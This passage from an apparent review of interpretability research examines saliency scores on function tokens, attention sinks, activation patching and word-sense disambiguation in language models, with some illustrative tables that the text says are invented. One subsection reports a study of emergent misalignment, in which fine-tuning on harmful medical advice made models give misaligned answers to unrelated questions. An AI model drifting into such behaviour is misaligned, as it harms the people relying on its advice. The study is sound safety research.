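Two interventions can distinguish the readings. The first replaces the comma with a mark that has a similar function, such as a dash, and measures the change in $S$. The second uses activation patching to copy the comma's hidden state after a middle layer from the "lender" run into the "angler" run. Both runs have the same comma, so any change in $S$ must come from information about the person. The numbers in the table are invented, and $S$ is 3 for the original sentence.

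| Reading of a high score for the comma | Exchange the comma for a dash | Copy the comma's hidden state from the "lender" run |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $S$ falls to 1 | $S$ stays near 3 |
| Storage | $S$ stays near 3 | $S$ falls to −2 |
| Artefact | $S$ stays near 3 | $S$ stays near 3 |

Reliance and storage can occur together, in which case $S$ changes in both tests. Deleting the comma is also useful in the first test. If deleting it changes $S$ but replacing it with a dash doesn't, $S$ depends on having some mark there, but not on which one, as with the function token in the toy model.

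The last row requires the most caution. If "bank" and the comma hold the same information, copying only one hidden state may change little, so the researcher has to copy both. Copying may also change little at the wrong layer, because the information may not have arrived yet or may already have moved to another position. A score isn't necessarily an artefact if the token carries no evidence about the right answer. A suppressor variable carries none, but the model relies on it, since exchanging it changes the output.

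### Random labels on strings of punctuation

Kamp, Bakker and Blok looked for artefacts by training models on three artificial datasets with random labels, so there was nothing to learn. In one dataset, every input contained the same 20 punctuation marks in a different random order. In another, each input was a random sequence of 20 periods and commas, and the third mixed "table", "the" and periods. Kamp and colleagues trained BERT and the newer ModernBERT on 8,000 examples from each dataset, with ten random seeds. As expected, the models did no better than chance.

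For each of 1,000 test strings, they recorded which token had the highest score. If neither the model nor the method had any preference, each position and each punctuation mark should come first equally often. They measured the departure from this with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. These are the results for the 20 different marks:

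| Method | Position, BERT | Position, ModernBERT | Type of mark, BERT | Type of mark, ModernBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Integrated gradients, not multiplied by the input | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients, multiplied by the input | 0.31 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
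| LIME | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

Partition SHAP approximates Shapley values for groups of tokens, and LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs for many altered copies of the text. In both models, the plain gradient was the method most strongly biased toward particular marks. On the periods and commas, its distance for position was 0.53 with BERT and 0.66 with ModernBERT, where it was strongly biased toward the beginning of the string. For integrated gradients without multiplication, the distances were 0.11 and 0.16.

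The methods disagreed about the same trained models, so at least some of these preferences come from the methods. A method's preferences can also vary with the model and the random seed. For example, the plain gradient's position figure for the 20 marks was 0.44 with BERT and 0.05 with ModernBERT.

Kamp and colleagues also found that the method that differed most from the others was usually the most biased. This held for position bias in all six combinations of model and dataset, and for token-type bias in four. They suggest that an outlier method is more likely to be wrong. However, the pattern is partly a result of the comparison itself, because if most methods are close to the uniform distribution, a method that is far from the others will also be far from uniform.

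Their stronger conclusion is that the bias comes from the method and not from the model, because the random labels gave the model nothing to learn. But a model trained on random labels still computes some function of the 20 marks, and that function might depend more on the first mark than on the others. When Kamp and colleagues removed the highest-scoring token, the average change in the probability of the given label was at most 0.01. With random labels, though, the changes would cancel even if they were large. If removing the token raised the probability by 0.2 in half the strings and lowered it by 0.2 in the other half, the average would be zero. The average absolute change would have been more informative.

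In the paper's second experiment, the models detected causal statements with F1 scores above 0.98. The words LIME scored highest for BERT were mostly causal verbs, such as "produce", "increases" and "depends". The tokens integrated gradients scored highest for ModernBERT included some causal verbs, but also punctuation, determiners and topic words such as "climate". Function words and punctuation ranked first more often in texts without any causal statement. This can happen because some word must have the highest score even when the evidence is the absence of a cue, which no word contains.

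### Attention sinks

Attention weights have a well-known bias toward attention sinks, which are positions that receive a large share of the attention although their tokens contribute little information. The sink is usually the first position in the text. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) summarises earlier research that connects sinks with "massive activations", unusually large hidden-state values that hardly vary with the context.

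Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, found an attention sink while measuring how attention declines with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, average attention to a token 95 positions back was 87% lower than to a token five positions back, but at 100 positions it was 3.7 times as high as at five. In their sampling scheme, a token 100 positions back could be at the beginning of the sequence. OPT-1.3B had a similar jump, to 2.6 times the level at five positions. They excluded the 100-position distance from their analyses.

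Sinks probably arise because attention weights have to add up to one. When a part of the network has nothing useful to transfer, it still has to put its weight somewhere. It can put most of it on a position whose contribution is close to zero. For a single attention computation, what reaches the current position is

$$z = \sum_i p_i v_i$$

where $p_i$ is the attention weight and $v_i$ the value that position $i$ supplies. Suppose the first token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.01, while "angler" has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 2. The first token contributes 0.009 and "angler" contributes 0.2, or 22 times as much. Someone who reads the weights as importance scores would get the order wrong.

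Still, the sink isn't irrelevant to the output. If we remove the first token, all the weight goes to "angler" and $z$ rises from 0.209 to 2. A gradient also responds to the sink. Let $u_j$ be the number from which the softmax computes the weight of position $j$. The derivative is

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial u_j} = p_j (v_j - z)$$

which is −0.18 for the first token and 0.18 for "angler". A small increase in the first token's $u_j$ takes weight away from "angler", so both derivatives have the same size. The first token regulates how much of the signal gets through without knowing anything about the angler. This may be one reason why the marker at the beginning of the text scored so high in Nguyen's Attribution Contract study, although he didn't test this explanation. In that case the high score would reflect reliance, not an artefact, but it would still say nothing about which words of the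 question mattered.

### What the hidden states of function tokens contain

Evidence that function-token positions hold information from other words goes back at least to BERT. Mohebbi, Modarressi and Pilehvar (2021), in *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict properties of a sentence from the average of its hidden states. They used gradients to score each position's contribution to the probe's decision. In the higher layers, periods and BERT's end-of-sentence marker contributed most to estimates of sentence length. Articles and the plural ending "s" contributed most when the probe decided whether the object was singular or plural.

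High scores on these tokens don't always show that they store information from the rest of the sentence. The article "a" itself indicates a singular noun, and the position of the final period almost determines the sentence's length. A better example of storage comes from a test in which the clauses on either side of a conjunction had been swapped. Mohebbi and colleagues found signs of the swap in the conjunction's hidden state. The conjunction is the same word either way, so that information must have come from elsewhere in the sentence. But the scores explain the decision of a probe that the researchers added, and they don't establish that BERT uses the information for its own predictions.

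Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, tested storage in models of the OPT, Phi and Llama families by trying to recover the preceding text from a single position. They combined that position's hidden states from all layers into one vector. A trained copy of the model then had to reconstruct the preceding text from this vector. The score for position $i$ is the reconstruction loss

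$$C_i = -\log P(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1} \mid \text{vector at } i)$$

where $w_1$ to $w_{i-1}$ are the preceding tokens. A low loss means that the position contains a lot of information about them. On passages from Wikipedia, determiners and punctuation marks had the lowest losses and nouns had some of the highest.

*Memory Retrieval and Consolidation in Large Language Models through Function Tokens* (Zhang, Lin and Li, 2025) proposes the function token hypothesis to explain such findings. According to the hypothesis, when the model generates text, function tokens activate the features of the context that best predict the next token. During training, the content words that follow function tokens account for most of the loss, so the model has to learn to collect useful information at those positions. This makes sense for a left-to-right model, which can often predict "States" after "United" with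 little information about the passage, but needs to use the passage's subject to predict the word after "the".

Zhang and colleagues also report that a small number of function tokens activate most of a model's features. Frequency could explain part of this. "The" and the comma occur in nearly every kind of text, so we would expect them to activate many different features even if function tokens had no special role.

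Reconstruction and feature counts cannot show that later positions use the information in a function token's hidden state. A trained decoder may find information there that the model never uses later. To support the claim that a particular output depends on this stored information, a researcher has to change the hidden state and measure the effect on that output.

### Removing function tokens

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted the tokens themselves instead of changing hidden states. They measured the accuracy of four models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and on BABILong-4k, where the relevant facts are scattered through up to 4,000 tokens of distracting text. In one condition, they asked GPT-4o to choose which stop words (common words such as "the", "and" and "in") and punctuation marks to delete while preserving the meaning. The table gives the accuracy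 of two of the models in per cent.

| Text | Llama-3-8B, MMLU | Mistral-7B, MMLU | Llama-3-8B, BABILong | Mistral-7B, BABILong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.0 | 42.3 | 38.8 | 37.3 |
| Without articles | 41.5 | 41.3 | 38.9 | 36.8 |
| Without punctuation | 41.9 | 41.1 | 35.9 | 32.2 |
| Without stop words | 36.5 | 35.9 | 33.1 | 32.4 |
| Without stop words and punctuation | 35.1 | 35.0 | 30.7 | 31.4 |
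| Deletions chosen by GPT-4o | 40.3 | 39.2 | 36.0 | 31.2 |

The models do worse without these tokens, which contradicts the idea that any score on a function token must be noise. But the results give little support to Razzhigaev and colleagues' conclusion that the models store important context there. Determiners were among the best positions for reconstructing the text, yet deleting the articles lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.5 percentage points and made no difference to Llama-3-8B on BABILong. Also, when a token is deleted, the model can collect the same information at the next position, so the experiment tests whether the model relies on the token, not whether it stores context there.

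Part of the loss could come from damage to the text. Without "in", "on" and "at", a question may become ambiguous. GPT-4o was supposed to avoid such changes, but on BABILong its selective deletions hurt Mistral-7B slightly more than deleting every stop word and punctuation mark. The same happened with Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose accuracy fell to 30.8% with GPT-4o's deletions and to 32.2% with the full deletions. These results are hard to explain if the loss depends on how much stored context disappears. The researchers also didn't test deleting the same number of content words, so we can't tell whether the models depend on function words more than on other words.

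Dangal and Shakya chose a content word as the target and replaced all the prepositions within a certain distance before it with newline characters. They then did the same for articles and for punctuation marks. As a control, they replaced an equal number of randomly chosen content tokens.

| Model | Distances at which replacing articles did more damage than the control | Prepositions | Punctuation |
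|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8 of 21 | 0 of 21 | 1 of 21 |
| OPT-1.3B | 2 of 21 | 16 of 21 | 0 of 21 |

Prepositions in OPT-1.3B were the only tokens whose replacement lowered the target's probability more than replacing content tokens did at most distances. With a 50-token window, replacing prepositions lowered it by 0.094, compared with 0.063 for the content-token control. With a five-token window, replacing prepositions had the smaller effect, 0.064 compared with 0.126. Replacing punctuation almost never had a larger effect than replacing content words in any of the models.

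These differences are modest given the noise, since Dangal and Shakya found that estimates could vary by a factor of two between identical runs. They also note that a newline isn't a neutral substitute, because it can itself mark structure. For OPT-1.3B, the paper's text lists 25 tokens among the distances at which prepositions had a significantly larger effect, but the table shows a larger drop for the content tokens at that distance.

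### Adding commas and adding attention

Dangal and Shakya then inserted tokens instead of replacing them. They put commas between adjacent content words, to roughly approximate clause boundaries, and compared this with inserting the same number of random content tokens at random places. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the commas lowered the target's probability by 0.007 and the random tokens by 0.029. The paper calls this a benefit of commas, but the commas still made predictions worse than inserting nothing, and apparently only disrupted the text less than the random tokens did.

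In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the commas improved the predictions, at least by one measure. At a distance of 50 tokens, the target word rose by an average of 3,294 places in the model's ranking of possible next words, compared with 280 for the random tokens used as a control. The model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, and the changes in probability were tiny. Dangal and Shakya acknowledge that some of the difference may come from where the tokens were placed and not their type, because the commas and the random tokens were put in different positions.

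Their most direct test concerned attention. They added a constant $\delta$ to the number from which the softmax computes each function token's attention weight, in every layer:

$$p_j = \frac{\exp(u_j + \delta_j)}{\sum_i \exp(u_i + \delta_i)}, \qquad \delta_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{for function tokens}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta = 2$, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and by 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. If attention weights measured importance, this should have noticeably changed the models' behaviour. GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B didn't improve significantly at any distance. In OPT-1.3B, small gains at short distances (2.8 percentage points at 15 tokens) and losses at longer ones (1.5 points at 40 tokens) roughly cancelled out. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5 points, but each LLaMA result comes from only two random seeds.

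Dangal and Shakya checked the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. At 40 to 90 tokens, where several of the null results occurred, the added constant may have had less effect on attention, for example because an attention sink absorbed most of the weight. They tested only base models with fewer than 3.5 billion parameters, on text from Wikipedia. Larger models trained to follow instructions may distribute attention differently.

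A second argument in the paper doesn't hold up. The models read four invented facts and had to rank the target name above the other three. With the target fact 80 tokens back, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Dangal and Shakya argue that this is the opposite of what one would expect from the decline in attention, but LLaMA-3.2-1B, which did worse, also had the steeper decline. A better argument is that both models did better as the distance grew and attention fell, although the facts also moved further apart in these trials, which may have made them easier to distinguish.

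Dangal and Shakya conclude that function tokens contribute through what their hidden states compute, not through the attention they receive. The first claim is the storage reading, but they never changed a hidden state directly, and they name activation patching as a next step. The second claim is too strong, because in a transformer the contents of the comma's hidden state can reach "and" only through attention. The null results are good evidence that the average attention a token receives is a poor measure of its importance. A few parts of the network may still carry the information, while parts that don't carry it dominate the average.

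### When content words score higher

Function words don't always have high saliency scores. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) tested whether scores computed for GPT-2, Phi-2 and Llama 2 could predict the brain activity of people listening to stories. They moved a ten-word window through the text of each story and scored each word in it for its contribution to predicting the word that followed the window. Content words scored higher than function words, and words at either end of the window scored higher than those in the middle.

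These are averages over many windows, so "the" could still have the highest score in a particular map. The windows were also short and had no chat template. But all the scores were computed at the embeddings by methods of the kind that Kamp and colleagues tested, so the finding makes it difficult to claim that gradient-based scores generally favour function words.

Rahimi and colleagues got a different result with layer conductance, a version of integrated gradients that measures how much of a word's influence passes through a given layer. In early layers, the scores depended on the type of word. In the last layer, almost all of the score went to the most recent word, whatever its type. If the window ended in "the", the last layer would assign nearly everything to "the", even though content words scored higher at the input. We should expect this if information from earlier words has moved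 to the last position by then. A map computed in a late layer can therefore give a function word a high score even when the model relies mainly on content words.

### Words of assurance in medical advice

People can also be wrong about which words should score high. Masud and Parvez (2026), in *TAME*, studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. Their examples were 6,849 answers containing bad medical advice. They scored the words in these training answers, so the scores differ from those in an ordinary saliency map of a prompt. The score of a token $y_i$ is the amount by which the training raised its log-probability:

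$$s_i = \log p_{\text{trained}}(y_i) - \log p_{\text{original}}(y_i)$$

In Llama-3.1-8B, medical terms made up 2.9% of the tokens but accounted for only 0.44% of the total score within the top 1% of tokens. Words expressing assurance or generality, such as "completely", "safe", "only" and "usually", made up 5.3% of the tokens and accounted for 12.9% of that score. So the training seemed to affect how confidently the model gave advice more than its medical vocabulary.

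To test whether high-scoring tokens mattered, Masud and Parvez trained smaller models on the same answers but ignored the prediction error on the 40% of tokens with the highest scores. The tokens stayed in the text, so the models could still read them. In a control, they ignored the error on a random 40% of tokens. They then asked each model eight questions unrelated to medicine, 100 times each, and had GPT-4o identify the misaligned answers.

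| Training | Misaligned answers, Llama-3.2-1B | Misaligned answers, Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 8.6% | 4.5% |
| Without a random 40% | 8.0% | 6.4% |
| Without the highest-scoring 40% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

This is strong evidence that the scores identified tokens that mattered for the effect, though it comes from a single training run per condition. It is much weaker evidence about words of assurance, which made up only 5.3% of all tokens and so at most about 13% of the masked tokens. An experiment that masked only words of assurance would test the claim about them directly.

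Rarity may also explain the pattern. Training tends to raise a token's probability more if the original model considered it unlikely, and the scores correlated with this unlikeliness at 0.68. Masud and Parvez therefore divided the tokens into five groups by unlikeliness and compared words within each group. In Llama, words of assurance were still over-represented among the top scores, by a median factor of 1.86. In Qwen, the factor fell to 1.10, so rarity explains most of the pattern there. The random mask doesn't control for rarity, since it removed the same number of tokens but less of the total prediction error. Masud and Parvez list a better-matched mask as future work.

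The masked model could also have avoided misalignment by learning less. On bad medical answers it hadn't seen, the Llama model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts text) was 12.5 after training with the highest-scoring tokens masked and 6.3 after full training. Perplexity with the highest-scoring tokens masked was 3.7 times as high as with random masking on words of assurance, but only 1.3 times as high on medical terms, so the model had evidently still learned much of the medical vocabulary. Masud and Parvez acknowledge that this difference results partly and directly from masking words of assurance more often.

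The list of assurance words includes "not", "only", "any", "all" and "just", which many function-word lists would also include. Masud and Parvez counted a word as an assurance word if it appeared on both their assurance and function-word lists. If they had removed function words first, they would have lost some of the tokens that led them to their hypothesis.

### Leaving tokens out of the map

Researchers often exclude formatting tokens before they compare or display scores. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* compares the scores for a model's answer with those for its explanation of that answer. For the Llama models, the excluded tokens include the beginning-of-text marker and the markers around each speaker's turn. Excluding them makes sense because the same template tokens occur in both prompts. If they score high both times, the two sets of scores will look similar regardless of what the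 model relied on in the question.

According to the main text, the method excludes punctuation as well, but according to an appendix, it keeps punctuation and stop words because they "may still reflect the model's learned reasoning behavior". Keeping them is safer because "not" or a question mark can change the meaning of a prompt, whereas a chat marker is the same in every conversation.

A researcher can exclude a token in two ways, which don't always give the same result. One is to compute all the scores and hide some of them afterwards, as Kamp and colleagues did with the markers at the beginning and end of their strings. The other is to keep the token unchanged while the method varies the rest of the input. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* does this when it perturbs the text. In the toy model with one cue and the function token "and", the choice has a large effect on the score of the cue:

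| Score for "angler" | "And" hidden afterwards | "And" kept unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.45 | 1.99 |
| Shapley values | 1.00 | 1.99 |
| Deletion | 1.99 | 1.99 |

Hiding the score for "and" leaves the cue's score unchanged, so the displayed scores no longer add up to the total. Keeping "and" fixed in the input while calculating the scores gives the cue credit for everything it contributes when "and" is present. This doesn't help gradient × input, because the cue still saturates the model. Deletion scores stay the same because deletion already leaves all the other tokens in place.

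Keeping template tokens unchanged usually fits the question better, since few people want to know what the model would do without its chat markers. The exception is someone investigating why a model answers differently under another template. Researchers who hide tokens after computing the scores can at least report what share of the total score those tokens had.

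## Claims about word sense

A saliency map that leaves out template tokens still shows a score for "bank". If that score is high in "The angler walked to the bank and", a reader might conclude that the model continued with "fished" because it understood "bank" as the side of a river. This is a sense-level claim, a claim that the meaning the model gives to a word, rather than its form, makes a stated difference to the output. It relies on premise 4 of the causal reading, that a token stands for the information it carries. But "bank" is the same token in the "lender" sentence, where it carries different information.

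### Why a token score can't express a sense

The score for "bank" is a single number that doesn't identify which sense of the word the model is using. A gradient norm can be identical in the two running example sentences. A signed score can be positive in one and negative in the other, but that doesn't show that the model distinguishes two senses. In the toy model with the tanh curve, the score for "and" switched from 1.99 to −1.99, although "and" means the same thing in both sentences.

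The score for the cue doesn't settle the matter either. "Angler" may make "fished" more likely simply because anglers fish, whatever kind of bank they walk to. Let $a$ be +1 for "angler" and −1 for "lender", and let $r$ be the model's reading of "bank", stored in the hidden state at that word, with +1 for the river and −1 for money. The cue determines the reading, so $r = a$, and the target output is

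$$S = u\,a + w\,r$$

Let $u$ measure the cue's direct influence and $w$ its influence through the reading of "bank". Gradient × input gives the cue a score of $u + w$. A model with $u = 3$ and $w = 0$ doesn't use its reading of "bank", while a model with $u = 0$ and $w = 3$ relies on it completely. In both models, the cue has a score of 3, a deletion effect of 3, and a replacement effect of 6.

To tell these models apart, we have to change $r$ and keep $a$ fixed. Setting $r$ to −1 in the "angler" sentence gives $S = u - w$, which is 3 for one model and −3 for the other. Activation patching can approximate this by copying the hidden state at "bank" from the "lender" run into the "angler" run.

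A claim about a word's sense also covers more sentences than a saliency map. "Canoeist", "heron" and "muddy" can all lead a model to read "bank" as a riverside, and each may get a different score in its own sentence even if the model uses the same reading of "bank" every time.

### A crossed design

To test a claim about word sense, a researcher has to vary the sense and the wording separately. The running pair changes the sense of "bank" while keeping the wording close, since only "angler" and "lender" differ. To change the wording within each sense, we can add "The canoeist hiked to the bank and" and "The cashier drove to the bank and". All four sentences have seven tokens, with "bank" in sixth place.

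The researcher first runs each sentence on its own. If sense matters, $S$ should be high for both river sentences and low for both money sentences, but the direct influence of the cues could produce the same result. The researcher therefore copies the hidden state at "bank", after a middle layer, from each of the other sentences into the "angler" run. The numbers below are invented. Before any copying, $S$ is 3 for the "angler" sentence.

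| Source of the copied state | $S$ for that sentence on its own | $S$ after copying, if the sense of "bank" matters | If other details about the person matter | If the prediction bypasses "bank" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The lender walked to the bank and" | −4 | −1 | −1 | 3 |
| "The cashier drove to the bank and" | −3.6 | −0.8 | 1.5 | 3 |
| "The canoeist hiked to the bank and" | 2.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3 |

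If the sense-level claim is true, the two money sentences should lower $S$ by similar amounts, and the other river sentence should hardly change it. The "lender" sentence alone can't establish the claim, because it would give the same result if the state at "bank" contained details about the lender unrelated to the meaning of "bank". Copying from the "lender" run lowers $S$ only from 3 to −1, while replacing the word itself lowers it to −4. The rest of the effect presumably reaches "and" by routes that avoid "bank".

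The topic of the text could also explain this pattern. Lenders and cashiers both appear in texts about money, so the state at "bank" might encode that topic rather than the sense of the word. The sentence "The lender canoed to the bank and" helps distinguish the two explanations because it combines a financial profession with a riverbank. Copying from it should leave $S$ near 3 if the sense matters, but $S$ should fall at least part of the way if the topic matters.

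The position where the researcher reads the prediction also matters. Here $S$ comes from "and", one position after the copied state, so the copy can affect $S$ only if later layers move the information from "bank" to "and". The information may be at "bank" only in some layers, so the researcher should try copying at several layers, and test other ambiguous words before generalising beyond "bank".

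### The hidden states of ambiguous words

In *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026) studied ambiguous words in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used homonyms, whose meanings are unrelated, such as "bank", and polysemes whose meanings have drifted apart, such as "mouse" for the animal and the computer device. A language model drafted sentences using each word in different senses, and the researchers edited them.

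For 156 to 167 homonym pairs per model, the study compared the ambiguous word's hidden states by cosine distance, which is 0 when two vectors point in the same direction. For 66 to 86 pairs in which the word occupies the same position in both sentences, it also copied the word's hidden state from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and the ranges cover both directions of copying.

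| Model | Distance: early layers | Middle | Late | Matching tokens after copying: early layers | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.07 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 34% | 77–79% | 96–97% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 28–34% | 73–78% | 95–96% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 23–24% | 66–69% | 95% |

The results for the polysemes were similar. In all three models, the hidden states were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved closer together. To see how the predictions developed, Scott and colleagues also applied the model's output step to the hidden state after every layer, a technique called the logit lens. The two predictions kept diverging and differed most in the late layers.

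Two hidden states can be separated by a small angle and still produce very different outputs. Suppose the states for two senses of a word are (2, 1) and (2, −1) after a middle layer, and (10, 1) and (10, −1) after a late layer. The cosine distance falls from 0.4 to 0.02. If the target output is four times the second number, it is still 4 for one sense and −4 for the other (leaving aside the rescaling that real models apply before the output). So a low cosine distance in a late layer doesn't show that a model has stopped distinguishing the senses. However, the paper overstates this finding when it claims that predictions differ most exactly where the states are closest. In its own figures, the early-layer states are at least as close as the late-layer ones.

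The patching result is harder to interpret, partly because of the paper's example, "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". In both sentences, the words that show which sense is meant come after "bank". A left-to-right model has processed only "I went to the bank" at that point, so its hidden state at "bank" is identical in both sentences at every layer, and copying it from one to the other would change nothing. The published list of patching sentences has a different pair, "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", in which "steep" and "local" come before "bank". The experiment therefore seems to have used suitable sentences for "bank", and the paper's example seems to describe it incorrectly.

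The larger set used for the distances does contain pairs with the problem. "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs" are listed as passing the checks for all three models, although the hidden state at "pen" must be the same in both. One check required the predictions to differ, which they can't at "pen". Either the researchers took the predictions from a later point in such sentences, or the list contains an error.

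Scott and colleagues copied the state at "the target position", meaning the ambiguous word. They don't say where they read the prediction, but it was almost certainly at the same word, because copying the state at "bank" after the last layer couldn't have changed a prediction made at the end of the sentence. In effect, they tested what the model predicts after "The steep bank" and "The local bank".

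The late-layer result is therefore nearly guaranteed. Copying the state after the final layer transfers the entire prediction by construction, as it does at "and" in the running sentences, and copying it a few layers earlier leaves little room for the prediction to change. The same would happen with "The red car" and "The old car", where nothing is ambiguous. The late-layer scores of 95% or more confirm that the copying worked, but they are not evidence about word sense.

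The comparison between early and middle layers is more informative. The researchers kept only pairs that originally shared fewer than 40% of their top ten tokens, so most of the early-layer matches may have existed before any copying. By the middle layers, the state at the ambiguous word determined most of the prediction, even though the remaining layers could still use the other sentence's context. Information that distinguishes the two predictions had therefore reached the word by then.

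This information may not be the word's sense, because each pair changes the sense and the wording together. The state after "The steep bank" could also contain the word "steep". Many pairs also change the part of speech, as in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and "They decided to arm the guards". After "decided to arm", the model predicts the object of a verb, which it could do from the part of speech alone. The researchers could separate these possibilities by copying the state from another sentence with the same sense, such as "The grassy bank holds the water".

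A control for the distances, run on Llama, compared the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". The median distance in the middle layers was 0.22, compared with 0.55 for homonyms, so word order can't be the whole explanation. But the reordered sentences share nearly all their words and the homonym sentences don't, so the larger distance could come from different surrounding words as well as from different senses.

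In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the activations of one layer to zero and measured how much the differences between the two sentences shrank in later layers. In GPT-2 and Qwen, zeroing an early layer removed about 100% of the distance between hidden states, while zeroing a late layer removed about 10% in GPT-2 and about 5% in Qwen. In Llama, the distance shrank by no more than about 14% at any depth, yet the difference between the predictions fell by 95% to 100%. They conclude that the models depend on different layers to disambiguate words.

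These percentages are difficult to compare. The paper describes zeroing the layer's whole hidden state, which would erase both sentences and remove every difference in every model if it were done at every position. The much smaller falls show that some information survived, but the paper doesn't explain where. Llama's differences in prediction were also so extreme in the late layers that some were infinite, which may help explain why they fell by nearly 100% after any disturbance.

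In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière (2025) examined how information from a disambiguating word reaches the ambiguous word. She used Pythia, a family of models with saved copies from many stages of training, and looked for attention heads (the parallel attention computations within a layer) that attend to the disambiguating word. In the 14-million- and 410-million-parameter models, she found heads whose attention to that word rose and fell with the model's ability to disambiguate during training. Disabling these heads made disambiguation worse, especially in the smaller model.

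This is causal evidence that the heads contribute to disambiguation, which the correlation with training progress couldn't provide. But some of the heads, particularly in the smaller model, were very sensitive to the cue's position and part of speech. They might help with "The angler walked to the bank" but fail when the cue is a verb or comes earlier in the sentence. Changing the wording while keeping the sense would reveal this limit.

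### Features that differ between senses

Other research looks for word sense in the output instead of the input. A model has one vector $w_v$ for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the token's logit is the dot product of this vector and the last hidden state, $z_v = h \cdot w_v$. All senses of "bug" share the same vector, so a high logit for "bug" doesn't distinguish the insect from the software fault.

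He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, split this logit into parts. They trained a small network to rebuild each vocabulary vector from an average vector $\mu$ and a limited number of shared directions $d_i$, called features, leaving a remainder $\rho_v$:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i \beta_{vi}\, d_i + \rho_v, \qquad z_v = h\cdot\mu + \sum_i \beta_{vi}\,(h \cdot d_i) + h\cdot\rho_v$$

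Each term in the sum is one feature's contribution to the logit. The weight $\beta_{vi}$ is fixed for the token, while $h \cdot d_i$ changes with the context. For the text "The programmer reproduced the crash and filed a", Qwen3.5-2B gave "bug" a logit 20.37 higher than "insect". The feature contributions added up to 20.43, leaving a remainder of −0.06. The largest contributions came from features associated with words such as "defect", "crash" and "debug".

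He and colleagues tested whether the contributions could identify senses in CoarseWSD-20, a collection of texts in which annotators labelled the senses of 20 ambiguous words. For each sense, they chose the eight features whose average contributions in the training texts differed most between that sense and the others. They assigned each new text to the sense whose eight features contributed most. The table gives the accuracy in per cent, with each sense counting equally.

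| Basis for the prediction | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-9B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight features per sense | 89.9 | 92.3 | 79.8 |
| The same, chosen with shuffled sense labels | 40.8 | 40.7 | 42.2 |
| All feature contributions | 94.7 | 97.0 | 89.2 |
| The full hidden state | 95.8 | 97.1 | 92.0 |

The Llama results cover only the 13 words that are single tokens in that model. In all three models, a few features contain most of the hidden state's information about the word's sense. This evidence is correlational, because the experiment showed that contributions vary with the annotators' labels but did not change the sense and measure the effect on the output. The features could also be responding to the topic of the text, since texts about insects differ from texts about software in many words besides "bug".

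The decomposition is arithmetic, so a contribution of 2 accounts for 2 units of the logit. In an appendix, He and colleagues also remove feature directions and compare the predicted fall in the score with the measured one. This intervention tests how well the decomposition describes the score, but a claim about word sense needs evidence that the model arrived at the score by interpreting a word in a particular way. They leave activation patching for future work.

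*Sparse Readout Prism* can't replace a saliency map either, because it explains the logit of a word the model might write next. In the running example, "bank" is part of the input, and the outputs are "fished" and "deposited". In the CoarseWSD-20 test, the ambiguous word often wasn't a likely next token. Its median rank was 174 in Qwen3.5-2B and 1,131 in the Llama model.

### When one sense is the default

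A cue can have little effect because the model would have chosen the same sense without it. *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) studies such default preferences with pseudowords, invented words that stand for existing ones. When a pseudoword had two unrelated meanings and the sentence favoured neither, the model's activations were closer to those for the more frequent of the two existing words.

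If a model's default sense of "bank" is the financial one, deleting "lender" may change the output very little, because the model would still use that sense. Deleting "angler" in another sentence would remove the only cue for the river sense. Deletion scores would therefore rate "angler" as important and "lender" as irrelevant, even though the model could detect both cues equally well and use the sense of "bank" in the same way in both sentences.

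Nguyen, Du and colleagues (2025), in *How Persuasive is Your Context?*, measured how far a text shifts a model from its default. They gave a model four dictionary definitions of a word and asked which one was suitable, first without any context and then after a sentence containing the word. In the simplest version of their targeted persuasion score, the result is the change in the probability of a chosen sense:

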